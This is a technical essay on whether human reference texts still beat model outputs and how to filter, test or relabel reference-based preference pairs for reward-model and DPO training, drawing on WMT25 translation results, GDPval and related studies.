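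All of this assumes that somebody judged the pair. The formula $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ applies to a verdict that could have gone either way, with odds that depend on the gap. A slightly larger gap makes the first text win slightly more often, so a statistician can estimate the gap from the verdicts. A source label always marks the human text as the winner, whether it is much better, slightly better or worse. Because the label doesn't change with the gap, its Fisher information about the gap is zero everywhere, even where a real verdict would be most informative.

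Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, has a model that covers both cases. It gives the probability of a verdict as $q = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\eta$ is a built-in lean towards one side, and $\beta$ is how strongly the judge responds to the difference. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The Fisher information about $\Delta$ is then

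$$I(\Delta) = \beta^2\, q(1-q).$$

An attentive judge has a large $\beta$. A source label is equivalent to a judge with $\beta = 0$ and an overwhelming bias towards the human text, so it provides no information.

Xing also points out that a label can look as random as possible and still carry no information about value. For example, if we shuffle the two texts in each reference pair and record whether the first or the second is "better", the labels look like a series of fair coin tosses. Each label carries one full bit of information, but that bit only identifies who wrote which text.

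Sun and colleagues reasonably assume that even honest judges become less accurate as the true difference between two texts shrinks, down to chance at a tie. Xing derives how many verdicts are needed to establish which text is better. With $\beta = 1$ and an error rate of 5%, a true gap of 1.5 requires at least two verdicts and a gap of 0.1 requires at least 324. But a developer rarely needs to settle a single pair, and verdicts on many near-tied pairs add up because they are all used to fit the same reward model weights. An even split may mean that the texts are equally good, or that the judges all missed a real but subtle difference.

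Suppose two texts are equally good, but the human one has one unit more of the style habit, and the reward model already has a style weight of 1. The score gap is 1, so the model gives the human text a 73% chance of winning. Honest judges prefer it 50% of the time, so training on their verdicts lowers the style weight by an average of 0.23 times the learning rate. Training on the source label, which makes the human text win every time, raises the weight by 0.27 times the learning rate. Moya and colleagues use the first effect to reduce a model's reliance on style, by adding equally good pairs with randomly assigned winners.

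## Testing whether the references still beat the model

A few hundred judged comparisons between references and model outputs can show whether source labels are worth using. These judgments are best collected before anyone builds the reference pairs. Xu and colleagues checked their pairs afterwards using the COMET metric, so it was unclear whether the human translations were no longer better than the model's or whether COMET had failed to measure the difference.

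### A blind comparison

The developer draws prompts at random from the reference set, leaving out any used to fine-tune the model, and has the current policy answer each one. Judges see the prompt, the human reference and the policy's answer, with the two texts unlabelled and in random order, and choose the better text or call a tie. The reference win rate is the share of comparisons the reference wins plus half the share of ties. Without a tie option, a judge who sees no difference must still pick one, and may choose the longer text or the one on the left.

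The judges have to be qualified, which for translation means reading both languages well, and they have to pay attention. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) used this format to compare human-edited translations with deliberately damaged copies, for instance with a name swapped or a negation added. Native speakers preferred the undamaged version in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties. Mixing a few such pairs into a real test would identify judges who aren't paying attention.

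A single overall score can hide where the references are better and where the model is. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an English-to-Serbian case in which a second judge reversed the result. On 40 documents, the official annotators gave GPT-4.1's translation 93.8 points out of 100 and the human one 86.8. A translation researcher then scored the same documents and gave the human translation 86.9 and GPT-4.1's 82.8. The researcher found errors in about 8% of the words in each, but marked 4.2% of the human translation as exceptionally idiomatic, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4.1's. One person's scores don't settle which translation was better, but they show why judges should rate accuracy and style separately. The developer also needs separate totals for each domain and language, since a large human lead in one can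 cancel out a deficit in another.

After each verdict, judges can guess which text a person wrote. If they usually guess right, the test wasn't really blind, and the texts contain source cues that a reward model could learn too.

### How many comparisons to collect

If the human text wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

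With 200 comparisons and a win rate of 54%, the 95% interval is 47% to 61%, or about 7 points either way. Narrowing it to 4 points either way takes about 600 comparisons, and 2 points takes about 2,400. Ties, counted as half a win, narrow the interval slightly. If $p$ is the win rate and a share $t$ of the verdicts are ties, the variance of a verdict falls from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p) - t/4$. With 20% ties, the interval from 200 comparisons shrinks to about 6 points either way.

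A test of 600 comparisons would have only about a 50% chance of showing that a true win rate of 54% is above 50%, and an 80% chance takes about 1,200. But few developers need to know whether the rate is above 50%. With 200 comparisons, a measured win rate of 54% would have an interval of 47% to 61%. Anywhere in that range, a source label carries less than 0.04 bit of information about which text is better, so 200 comparisons are enough to reject source labels. They are also enough to support source labels when the lead is wide. A measured win rate of 84% would have an interval of 79% to 89%, where a label carries between 0.26 and 0.50 bit. At the $4 a pair that Thai and colleagues paid literary translators, 200 comparisons cost $800.

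The 200 comparisons are enough for only one domain in one language. Dividing them among four domains leaves 50 for each, which widens the interval to 14 points either way. A developer who might keep the source labels for legal texts but drop them for news therefore needs about 200 comparisons for each domain.

The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. The English literary test at WMT25, the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, had 85 segments, all from the first two chapters of one amateur story, so verdicts on them are weak evidence about fiction beyond that story. For the same reason, judging a new prompt adds more information than having a second person judge an old one. Having two people judge some of the pairs is still useful for measuring how often they agree.

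### Human references at WMT25

Translation has a long public record on this question because WMT scores its human references alongside the machine translations. Kim and colleagues found that, in the evaluations that used detailed error marking, the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024), which covered more languages with a simpler protocol, placed the human reference in the winning cluster, the top-ranked group with no clear statistical separation between its members, in 7 of 11 pairs. In 2025 the share fell to 6 of 15.

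For most language pairs in 2025, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error in a passage as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. Each passage received two annotations. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, professional translators also assigned each error a category, and a formula calculated the score from the errors.

Translation agencies produced the references. They had instructions to write text that read as if someone had written it in the target language, and not to post-edit machine output. Different partners paid for different languages, so quality may have varied. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that these translations don't necessarily get the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would.

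The test texts may be harder than a developer's own prompts. Where the organisers had enough material, they kept the documents that a model predicted would be hardest to translate, and judges then scored the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. The scores are also averages for whole systems, which don't convert into a reference win rate, because a translation can win most comparisons narrowly and still have the lower average if a few passages are bad.

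Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human reference in 10 of the 15 language pairs. It led by a wide margin in some of them, scoring 83.4 against 70.5 for the human translation from English to Russian, and 90.7 against 82.8 from Czech to German.

For its 2026 conference, WMT (2026) planned to have judges compare translations directly, which is closer to the test a developer needs. But it also encouraged translators to post-edit machine output and left many language pairs without a human reference, so its references no longer show how unaided translators compare with models. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) built references for 16 of the pairs by selecting from machine translations, including ten pairs that had no human reference. In the conference's human evaluation, these references matched the strongest systems where the selection had kept a leading model's translation,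 and scored up to 17 points below them where it hadn't.

### Professional work and medical advice

Outside translation, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is close to the test described above. Professionals in 44 occupations, averaging 14 years' experience, set tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared this work with a model's version without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. On a subset of 220 tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons in September 2025.

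That figure counts every tie as a win for the model, so it makes the two sides look closer than they were. The professionals won the other 52.4% of comparisons outright. If 10% of the comparisons were ties, and half of those are credited to the professionals, the reference win rate was about 57%.

The top model has since overtaken the human references. Slides on *GDPval* for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference put its wins and ties, again combined, at roughly 74%, so the human version won about 26% of the comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, the reference win rate would be about 31% with 10% ties, and would reach one half only if 48% of all comparisons were ties. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the public leaderboard reports a separate win rate, which is the figure to check because it excludes ties.

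Three people graded each of three outputs for each of 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Treating these comparisons as independent would overstate the precision, giving a margin of error of about ±2 points. The margin is nearly ±7 points if each task counts as a single observation, and the true figure is somewhere between the two. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

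OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tested whether physicians could improve on a model's answers to health questions. Physicians wrote better answers when shown those from September 2024 models, but no longer did so when shown those from April 2025 models. A model graded the answers against checklists written by physicians, so a short, sensible answer could lose points for what it left out. The result still weakens the case for treating an expert's revision as the better text, because the expert may try to improve an answer and fail.

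As early as 2020, labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study preferred a small model's summaries to those written by Reddit posters.

### What misleads the test

Automatic metrics cost less than human evaluation, but they are least reliable for a model trained on them. Before the human evaluation, WMT25 ranked all the systems with a combination of metrics and AI judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained using a metric and an AI judge closely related to those in the ranking, came first in all but one language pair. Human judges ranked it much lower in several languages. In Japanese it shared eighth place, more than nine points behind the human reference. In Egyptian Arabic it scored 3.2 points out of 100.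 Kocmi and colleagues note that systems in that pair tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a mistake that metrics without a target-language label would probably miss.

Kanojia and colleagues encountered the same weakness when they used metrics to pick the best of many translations. For 54 of 198 documents to be translated into Kazakh, the selected text was in another language, nearly always Russian.

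Even without such failures, metrics are poor at the comparison this test requires. On WMT25 data, Kanojia and colleagues found that three reference-free metrics agreed with human judges about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time. If references truly won 90% of comparisons, a metric with 58% accuracy and random errors would measure a win rate of only 56%. A developer who trusted that number would discard excellent source labels.

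AI judges can do better than this, but not in every language. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, nearly as often as the human graders agreed with each other (71%). In translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models sometimes agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, but concluded that models could not yet replace human judges, and that agreement was weakest for languages with little training data. At WMT25, two AI judges gave the Icelandic reference one of the lowest average scores of any human translation, while human judges ranked it first, ten points ahead of the best system. One of the AI judges, Command A, had no training aimed at Icelandic and scored the reference 15 points lower than the other AI judge did.

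An AI judge may also penalise human translations that depart from the structure of the source. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests this as one possible reason for differences in how its judge scored human references, because post-edited translations stay close to that structure and translations from scratch often don't. If that is right, the same judge would understate the win rate of the references that professionals had translated most freely.

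The references may also be hasty work. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages from 2022 to 2024, depending on the language pair. The 2023 Chinese-to-English reference ranked 12th of 16, while the references for the other two pairs ranked first. A developer with that reference set would be right to reject source labels for it. But its low rank doesn't show that human translators had fallen behind, so references from a new supplier would need their own test.

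References drafted with AI can skew the test in either direction. If the writer made only small changes to a similar model's output, the two texts will be close and the test will show parity, regardless of how well an unaided writer would have done. If the writer used a much stronger model, the reference may win easily, but only because one model is better than the other. The developer should find out how the references were written and report results for the AI-assisted ones separately.

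Formatting can decide comparisons that are supposed to be about content. GPT-5 lost GDPval comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to inspect its layouts, check its work and write more briefly removed the squares and raised its win rate by five points. At WMT25, annotators marked 77% of the words in one system's Serbian translations as errors, apparently in large part because the translations used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The researcher's second pass put the figure at 15%. Unless format is part of the task, both texts should be in the same format before the judges see them.

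Some cues remain after this kind of cleaning. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, and noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader with a firm opinion about AI could have let any of these cues influence their grading.

### Where people still write better

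At WMT25 the human reference came first outright in five language pairs: English to Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic, and Japanese to Chinese. It tied for first in Korean. It led by ten points in Icelandic, about four in Estonian and under two in Egyptian Arabic. The systems date from 2025, so some of these leads have probably shrunk. In GDPval, when professionals still beat the models, it was most often because the models didn't follow the instructions.

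Those comparisons are with the best systems available, but a developer's references need to beat only the model being trained. The table gives the WMT25 human scores for the reference, the best machine system and Gemma 3 27B, the kind of open model a developer might want to improve.

| Language pair | Human reference | Best system | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 45.9 |
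| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 56.0 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 75.6 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 61.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 82.0 |

In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the reference scored below the best system but still 37 points above Gemma. Source labels would probably have been right for most of the Bhojpuri pairs. In Czech-to-German translation, Gemma scored within a point of the reference, so the labels would have been nearly useless.

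A small gap between the reference and the model's output can also mean that both are bad. In translation from English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the human reference scored 9.6 out of 100 and Gemini's translation scored 9.8. The judges barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.17. In a case like that, a developer would need better judges, and quite possibly better references, before deciding anything about source labels.

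## Filtering out near-tied pairs

If the test shows that the references still win only slightly more often than they lose, a developer may drop the pairs whose texts are closest in quality and keep the source labels on the rest. This helps only if the human text wins the clear pairs more often than the close ones. Filtering doesn't improve the accuracy of the labels when the model is at parity with the references, and it reduces their accuracy once the model is ahead.

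### The procedure

The developer scores both texts of each pair, subtracts one score from the other to get the score gap, and chooses a threshold $t$. A pair stays in the data only if

$$|s(x,y_h) - s(x,y_m)| \ge t,$$

where $s$ is the score, $y_h$ the human text and $y_m$ the model's. Because the formula ignores the sign of the gap, the filter is two-sided: a pair survives if either text is clearly ahead.

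*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used scores this way to build preference data for models that transcribe scanned Portuguese documents. Each of 23,726 documents had five transcriptions, four from models and one that served as the training target, which made ten pairs per document and 237,260 in all. An AI judge scored every transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and file structure. The filter, which also removed outliers, left 49,170 pairs, about 21%. The researchers started with two judges but dropped one after people read the scores and found it less consistent.

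### What the score measures

Whether a pair counts as near-tied depends on how the answers are scored. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives two examples. In the first, the task was to write a sentence containing the word "dense", and both answers were acceptable sentences about a forest. A leading reward model scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while a judge working from a checklist gave them 97.3 and 96.6. In the second, the task was to write a greeting in Spanish. One answer was correct and the other was a jumble of fragments from several languages. An AI judge with a general prompt gave both 100, while the checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0. A filter based on the reward model could have kept the forest pair as a clear win, and one based on the judge with the general prompt would have dropped the Spanish pair as a tie.

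The checklist is a set of yes-or-no requirements that a language model writes for each prompt, such as whether the text is in Spanish. The judge scores every requirement 25 times and averages the results, and small programs check whatever can be checked exactly. Grading answers to 130,000 prompts this way took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Scoring each requirement five times instead took less than half as long and kept much of the benefit.

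A reference-free metric needs far fewer resources for translation, but Kanojia and colleagues found that it was not much better than chance at picking the better of two translations. Another option is an ensemble of reward models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten on the same preference data in different random orders and averaged their score gaps for each pair. The spread among the ten gaps indicates how reliable the average is.

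An ensemble trained on source labels would be useless for filtering those same labels, because all ten reward models could learn to recognise the author, and their agreement would look like confidence about quality. The ensemble therefore has to learn from other data, preferably judged comparisons.

The cheapest score comes from the starting model itself. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, kept a pair only if

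$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the text. Dividing by length gives an average log-probability per token, so long and short texts are comparable. The formula doesn't use the probabilities to decide which text is better. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of model-written answers with GPT-4 ratings, pairs with larger probability gaps also had larger rating gaps.

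This score works poorly on reference pairs. A model draws its output from its own probabilities, so that output usually has a higher probability per token than a person's text. If the model's text averages a log-probability of −0.5 per token and the human text −1.5, the gap is 1 and the pair passes a threshold of 1, even if the texts are equally good. The filter would then favour pairs in which the human text is least like the model's, which are also the pairs that make authorship easiest to learn. UltraFeedback has less of this problem because its answers come from a pool of seventeen models. There is also no agreement that large gaps are the useful ones. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a study of models that read images, keeps only the central 95% of log-probability gaps.

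The score used to filter pairs can matter more than the threshold. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, trained the same image-reading model on its own answers, filtered in two ways. Choosing pairs by whether the final answer was correct lowered the average over three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while using a detailed rubric for each question raised it to 82.7.

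### What the filter does to source labels

Suppose for now that the score measures quality perfectly and that the true gap, human minus model, is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The human text is better whenever the gap is positive, so source labels are right 69% of the time. Dropping the half of the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps puts the threshold at 0.76 and leaves 500 of every 1,000 pairs. The labels are right on 397 of those 500, or 79%.

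The improvement comes entirely from the mean. For normal gaps with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, the chance that the human text is the better one, given an absolute gap of $d$, is

$$P(\text{human better} \mid d) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2\mu d}{\tau^2}\right).$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the human text won a pair with gap $d$ is $\sigma(d)$, which is 52% at a gap of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. With a mean of zero, the probability is 50% at every gap, so no threshold can help. With a negative mean, the human text is most likely to have lost in the pairs with the largest gaps.

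| Pairs dropped | Labels right, mean 0.5 | Labels right, mean 0 | Labels right, mean −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 50% | 79% | 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |

Xu and colleagues' French and Spanish pairs behaved like the middle column, since the model's translation still won nearly half of them after filtering.

Filtering removes near-ties but does not correct reversed labels. In the example with a mean of 0.5, it cuts the wrong labels from 309 to 103 per 1,000 original pairs. The remaining 103 are the worst mistakes, because in each one the model's text is better by at least 0.76 but is labelled as worse.

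Filtering with a realistic score improves the labels less. If the scorer's error has the same standard deviation as the true gaps, dropping the half of the pairs with the smallest measured gaps raises label accuracy only from 69% to 73%. The error makes some close pairs look clear enough to keep and causes some clear pairs to be dropped.

Dropping too many pairs reduces the total information in the labels. At 69% accuracy, a source label carries about 0.11 bit of information about which text is better, so 1,000 pairs together carry about 109 bits. Dropping 20% of the pairs raises the total to 127 bits because the remaining labels are more reliable, and dropping half raises it to 132. Dropping 90% leaves only 54 bits, even though 90% of the remaining labels are correct.

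The filter also changes the balance between quality and style. Dropping half the pairs raises the average quality gap from 0.5 to 0.91. In the earlier two-feature example, the human texts also lead by 1.5 on a habit of style. Filtering doesn't change that lead as long as the habit is unrelated to quality. Training on the filtered pairs therefore pushes a reward model towards quality more strongly than before, but still less strongly than it pushes the model towards style.

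### Keeping only the pairs the human text wins

A one-sided filter drops every pair in which the model's text scores higher, whatever the size of the gap. If the score measures quality perfectly, every remaining source label is right, even when the model is at parity with the human writers.

The filter is only as good as the score it uses. At parity, if a metric agrees with human judges 58% of the time and its errors are random, 58% of the labels left after filtering will be correct. In effect, the developer is using the metric's labels and discarding every pair where the metric scored the model's text higher. The human text is still labelled as preferred in every remaining pair, so any cue to a text's source predicts the label as well as it did before.

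The filter also changes the mix of prompts. In the earlier set, the human text wins 90% of legal comparisons and 10% of news comparisons, with 1,000 pairs of each. A one-sided filter that uses a perfect score keeps 900 legal pairs and 100 news pairs. News falls from half the data to a tenth, and the remaining news pairs are those where the model did unusually badly. A reward model trained on this set learns a lot about the model's legal mistakes and very little about what separates a good news text from a very good one. A two-sided filter would keep equal numbers of legal and news pairs if the gaps in the two groups mirrored each other, but most of the news labels would be wrong.

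The closest experimental comparison used a stronger model in place of the human. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) had a model write several answers to each prompt, added GPT-4o's answer, had GPT-4o rate them all, and trained on pairs whose ratings differed by a minimum amount. In the full procedure, the model's own answers could win. Models trained with each of three cut-down versions, including one that accepted only pairs GPT-4o's answer had won, scored 6 to 10 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares the trained model's answers with another model's. Varying the minimum gap from 1 to 5 changed the score by at most 2.4 points.

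Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o both supplied the winning answers and judged the benchmark. The restricted version also excluded every pair made up of two of the model's own answers, and their absence may explain its result. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about keeping only the pairs in which the reference wins.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had better results with a one-sided filter on ordinary preference data in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They scored five public datasets with a separate reward model, which disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels in four of them. They dropped the pairs it disagreed with and used DPO to train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The average over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Unlike source labels, the labels in these datasets mostly reflected some assessment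 of the answers, so a disagreement was more likely to mean that the label was wrong.

The same filter was not enough when Djuhera and colleagues pooled the five datasets. With only this filter, the pooled data gave the Llama model an average of 51.7, against 54.0 for the best single dataset without any filter. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the model scored 13.8 instead of 22.7. In a mixture also filtered for prompt quality, reasoning prompts made up 5.8% of the data, compared with 19.0% of the best single dataset. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, which raised the average from 54.2 to 55.4. Another 3,000 pairs, from the under-represented information-seeking and reasoning prompts, raised it to 56.0. Pooling and filtering both changed the mix of prompts, so the imbalance can't be attributed to the one-sided filter alone. Counting the prompts by type before and after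 any filter is still worthwhile.

### How much to drop

The oldest detailed evidence comes from the ten-model ensemble. Its average gap, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. On held-out pairs, the original labels agreed with GPT-4's for 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps, 54% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps.

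They then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two lowest tenths produced reward models worse than guessing, and the next two produced reward models that were right about half the time. The other six worked well. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths turned them into useful data.

A two-sided filter would have removed much of the uninformative data with gaps near zero and kept the most strongly reversed pairs, whose gaps are large in absolute value. One of these reversed pairs, about how to study for a test, had an average gap of −5.86.

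The clearest pairs were not the best training data either. When the reward model was trained on the clearest tenth of pairs, its training loss fell quickly towards zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose. The researchers attributed this to the model learning surface patterns. Setting the target labels slightly below certainty reduced the problem. If labels are based on each response's source, an obvious cue to that source would be one such pattern.

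Later studies trained policies directly with DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Results got steadily worse as the gap shrank. About half of the dataset has a rating gap below 1, so a strict filter would remove much of the data.

Diwan and colleagues tested their log-probability filter on the same dataset, with GPT-4 scoring the trained models out of 10. Mistral 7B did best with 70% of the pairs, which raised its score from 6.96 to 7.13. Keeping 48% raised it by only 0.01. Two Llama models gained 0.14 and 0.40 with 57% and 31% of the pairs, though the paper's table and text differ on which model gained more. The differences are small and reported without error bars, and no single threshold was best for all three models. There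 is stronger evidence that a model could do about as well on half the data.

In the checklist experiment, the researchers compared two ways of measuring the gap: the difference in the overall checklist score, and the largest difference on any one requirement. When they dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of measure made almost no difference. When they dropped 90%, performance collapsed on both benchmarks. They concluded that some of the harder pairs are worth keeping, which may be right, but they compared the two filters only with each other. Training on a random tenth of the pairs might have worked just as badly, in which case the problem was too little data rather than too few hard pairs.

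Yu and colleagues tested whether larger gaps still help once near-tied pairs are excluded. All their pairs had to differ by at least 5 rubric points. Among these pairs, choosing the largest gaps gave an average score of 61.0, choosing at random 60.8, and choosing the smallest 60.0, so the size of the gap mattered little above the minimum.

### What close pairs are still good for

Reward models learn clear pairs reliably, as the experiments with separate bands show. But as a policy improves, its answers to a prompt get closer in quality, and a reward model trained only on clear pairs may not have learned to rank them. Shen and colleagues' argument about evenly matched chess players also supports keeping close pairs.

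Both can be right, because a reward model can learn a fine distinction from a close pair only if someone judged the pair. In the example with a mean of 0.5, the source labels on the dropped half were right 59% of the time and carried about a tenth as much information per pair as those on the kept half. Developers who rely on source labels therefore lose little by dropping close pairs, but those with judged labels should be more hesitant to drop them.

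Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs whose ratings differed by at least 0.5, then used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the other 7,387 pairs. This did better than DPO on all the pairs. On close pairs, DPO can lower the probability of both texts, and fine-tuning avoids that because it has no rejected text. For reference pairs, this would mean imitating the human text without treating it as better than the model's, which is reasonable as long as the human text is good enough to imitate. A developer can also send the close pairs to a judge and keep any ties in the data, labelled as ties.

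### Choosing a threshold on judged pairs

The developer can also use the blind comparisons from the earlier test to set the threshold, provided none of them go into training. The developer scores those pairs with the intended filter, groups them into bands by absolute score gap, and checks how often the judges preferred the human text in each band. If that share rises with the gap, filtering will improve the source labels. If it stays near one half, no threshold will help. If it falls, filtering will leave a larger share of wrong labels.

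In the example with a mean of 0.5, a perfect score would give about 59% in the closer half and 79% in the clearer half. With 200 judged pairs, that difference is about three times its standard error, so the test would probably detect it. With the noisy scorer, the figures would be about 65% and 73%, and it would take nearly 500 pairs for the difference to reach two standard errors.

The same pairs can be used to test the score. In each band, the developer counts how often the judges preferred the text with the higher score. If the judges agree with the score on pairs with large gaps but prefer the human text in only half of them, the score reflects real differences in quality and the problem is the source labels. For translation metrics, *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes tie calibration, which picks the gap below which two scores should count as equal by comparing the metric's rankings, including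 ties, with people's. That gap is a sensible starting point for choosing a threshold.

Choosing what share of pairs to keep is safer than copying a score-gap threshold from another dataset. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) makes this point about a margin used inside a training loss, where keeping the same fraction of two datasets can require very different margins because their score gaps are spread differently. The same applies to domains and languages within one reference set, where a single threshold can remove most pairs from one group and few from another.

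Trying many thresholds on the same 200 pairs will make the best one look better than it is, so the developer should compare two or three and confirm the choice on separate judged pairs. If there is money for extra training runs, the most useful one is on a random sample the same size as the filtered set, because it shows whether the filter did anything beyond shrinking the dataset.

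## Relabelling pairs by quality and recording ties

A two-sided filter leaves the most clearly reversed source labels in place. Correcting them requires a judge who compares the texts and may choose either one, which makes the human text one candidate among several.

### The human text as one of three candidates

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the United Nations experiment, tried this for translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They first checked the quality of the human texts in FLORES-200 by comparing them with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. The comparison covered 2,009 sentences in each of ten directions, between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Two large reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three versions of each sentence. The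 table gives the share of sentences in which the model's translation scored higher than the human text.

| Model and direction | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA, into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA, out of English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4, out of English | 49% | 38% |

The models look much better when translating into English than out of it, probably in part because FLORES was made by having people translate English sentences into the other languages. The English reference is therefore the original text, and the model is translating a translation back into English. In one example, the English is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and the Chinese translator added that the CEP is Haiti's provisional electoral council. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, however, treat the missing name as an omission in the human English text. Translation out of English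 gives a fairer comparison between models and translators, and there the models scored higher in fewer than half of the sentences.

The history of the sentence doesn't matter for labelling. Judged as a translation of the Chinese, the English original leaves something out, but a label based on source would still have marked it as the better text.

To build their training pairs, the researchers averaged the two metrics' scores for the human text, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's own. They labelled the highest-scoring text as preferred and the lowest as rejected, and discarded the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs. They also added 1,000 pairs labelled by people, which had little effect. Human references made up from 17% of the texts in the German data to 27% in the Czech data, whereas three evenly matched sources would each supply a third. Taking the best and worst of three also selects the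 pair with the widest score gap for each sentence, which partly achieves the effect of filtering without losing any prompts.

### Training on the best and worst translations

Their training objective, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), changes DPO in two ways:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the starting model, which means that only one model has to sit in memory and process each text. The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred translation, and it keeps the policy close to the texts that the judge liked. The researchers trained ALMA on the pairs once, with $\beta = 0.1$, and updated only 12 million added parameters. These are the average scores on the WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022:

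| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 80.1 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 92.9 |
| ALMA before training | 81.5 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Fine-tuned on preferred texts | 82.0 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 92.5 |
| DPO | 81.4 | 86.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| CPO | 82.4 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 94.1 |

CPO improved every average, but DPO on the same pairs made the model slightly worse, so relabelling alone was not enough. Adding the fine-tuning term to ordinary DPO also improved results significantly, so that term may account for much of CPO's gain. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues did not train a model on the source labels for comparison, so it is unclear how much the corrected labels contributed.

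They tested whether the rejected text has to be a good one. They replaced the lowest-scoring translation with a damaged copy of the preferred one, with some words deleted at random and others swapped. The average KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English fell from 85.7 to 83.1. A policy that already translates well rarely drops words at random, so it learns little from being trained to avoid doing so. This is one more reason to keep close pairs that someone has already judged.

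### Learning the judge's preferences

The metrics that chose the preferred translations also measured the improvement, the same weakness as in the COMET scores for the United Nations data.

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues recognised this problem and investigated it in several ways. When they retrained the model on labels from one metric at a time, scores on both metrics rose, whichever metric had supplied the labels. Each metric scored the model trained on its own labels highest, but by less than half a point. This is only partly reassuring, because the two metrics belong to the same family, but scores on BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, also rose.

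They also argued that if the metrics' bias explained the improvement, DPO and fine-tuning on the same data should have raised the scores too. This is less convincing, because a loss that fits the labels better will also fit whatever bias the labels contain.

The best evidence is the human evaluation, in which four bilingual speakers rated 400 Chinese-to-English sentences from 0 to 6 without knowing which model had produced which translation. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the old model to 5.16 for the new one. The new model's translation was better in about 37% of cases, the old model's was better in 22%, and the rest were ties. That lead is about four times its standard error, so the improvement in Chinese-to-English translation was real. The raters did not evaluate translations out of English, where KIWI-XXL scores had risen most.

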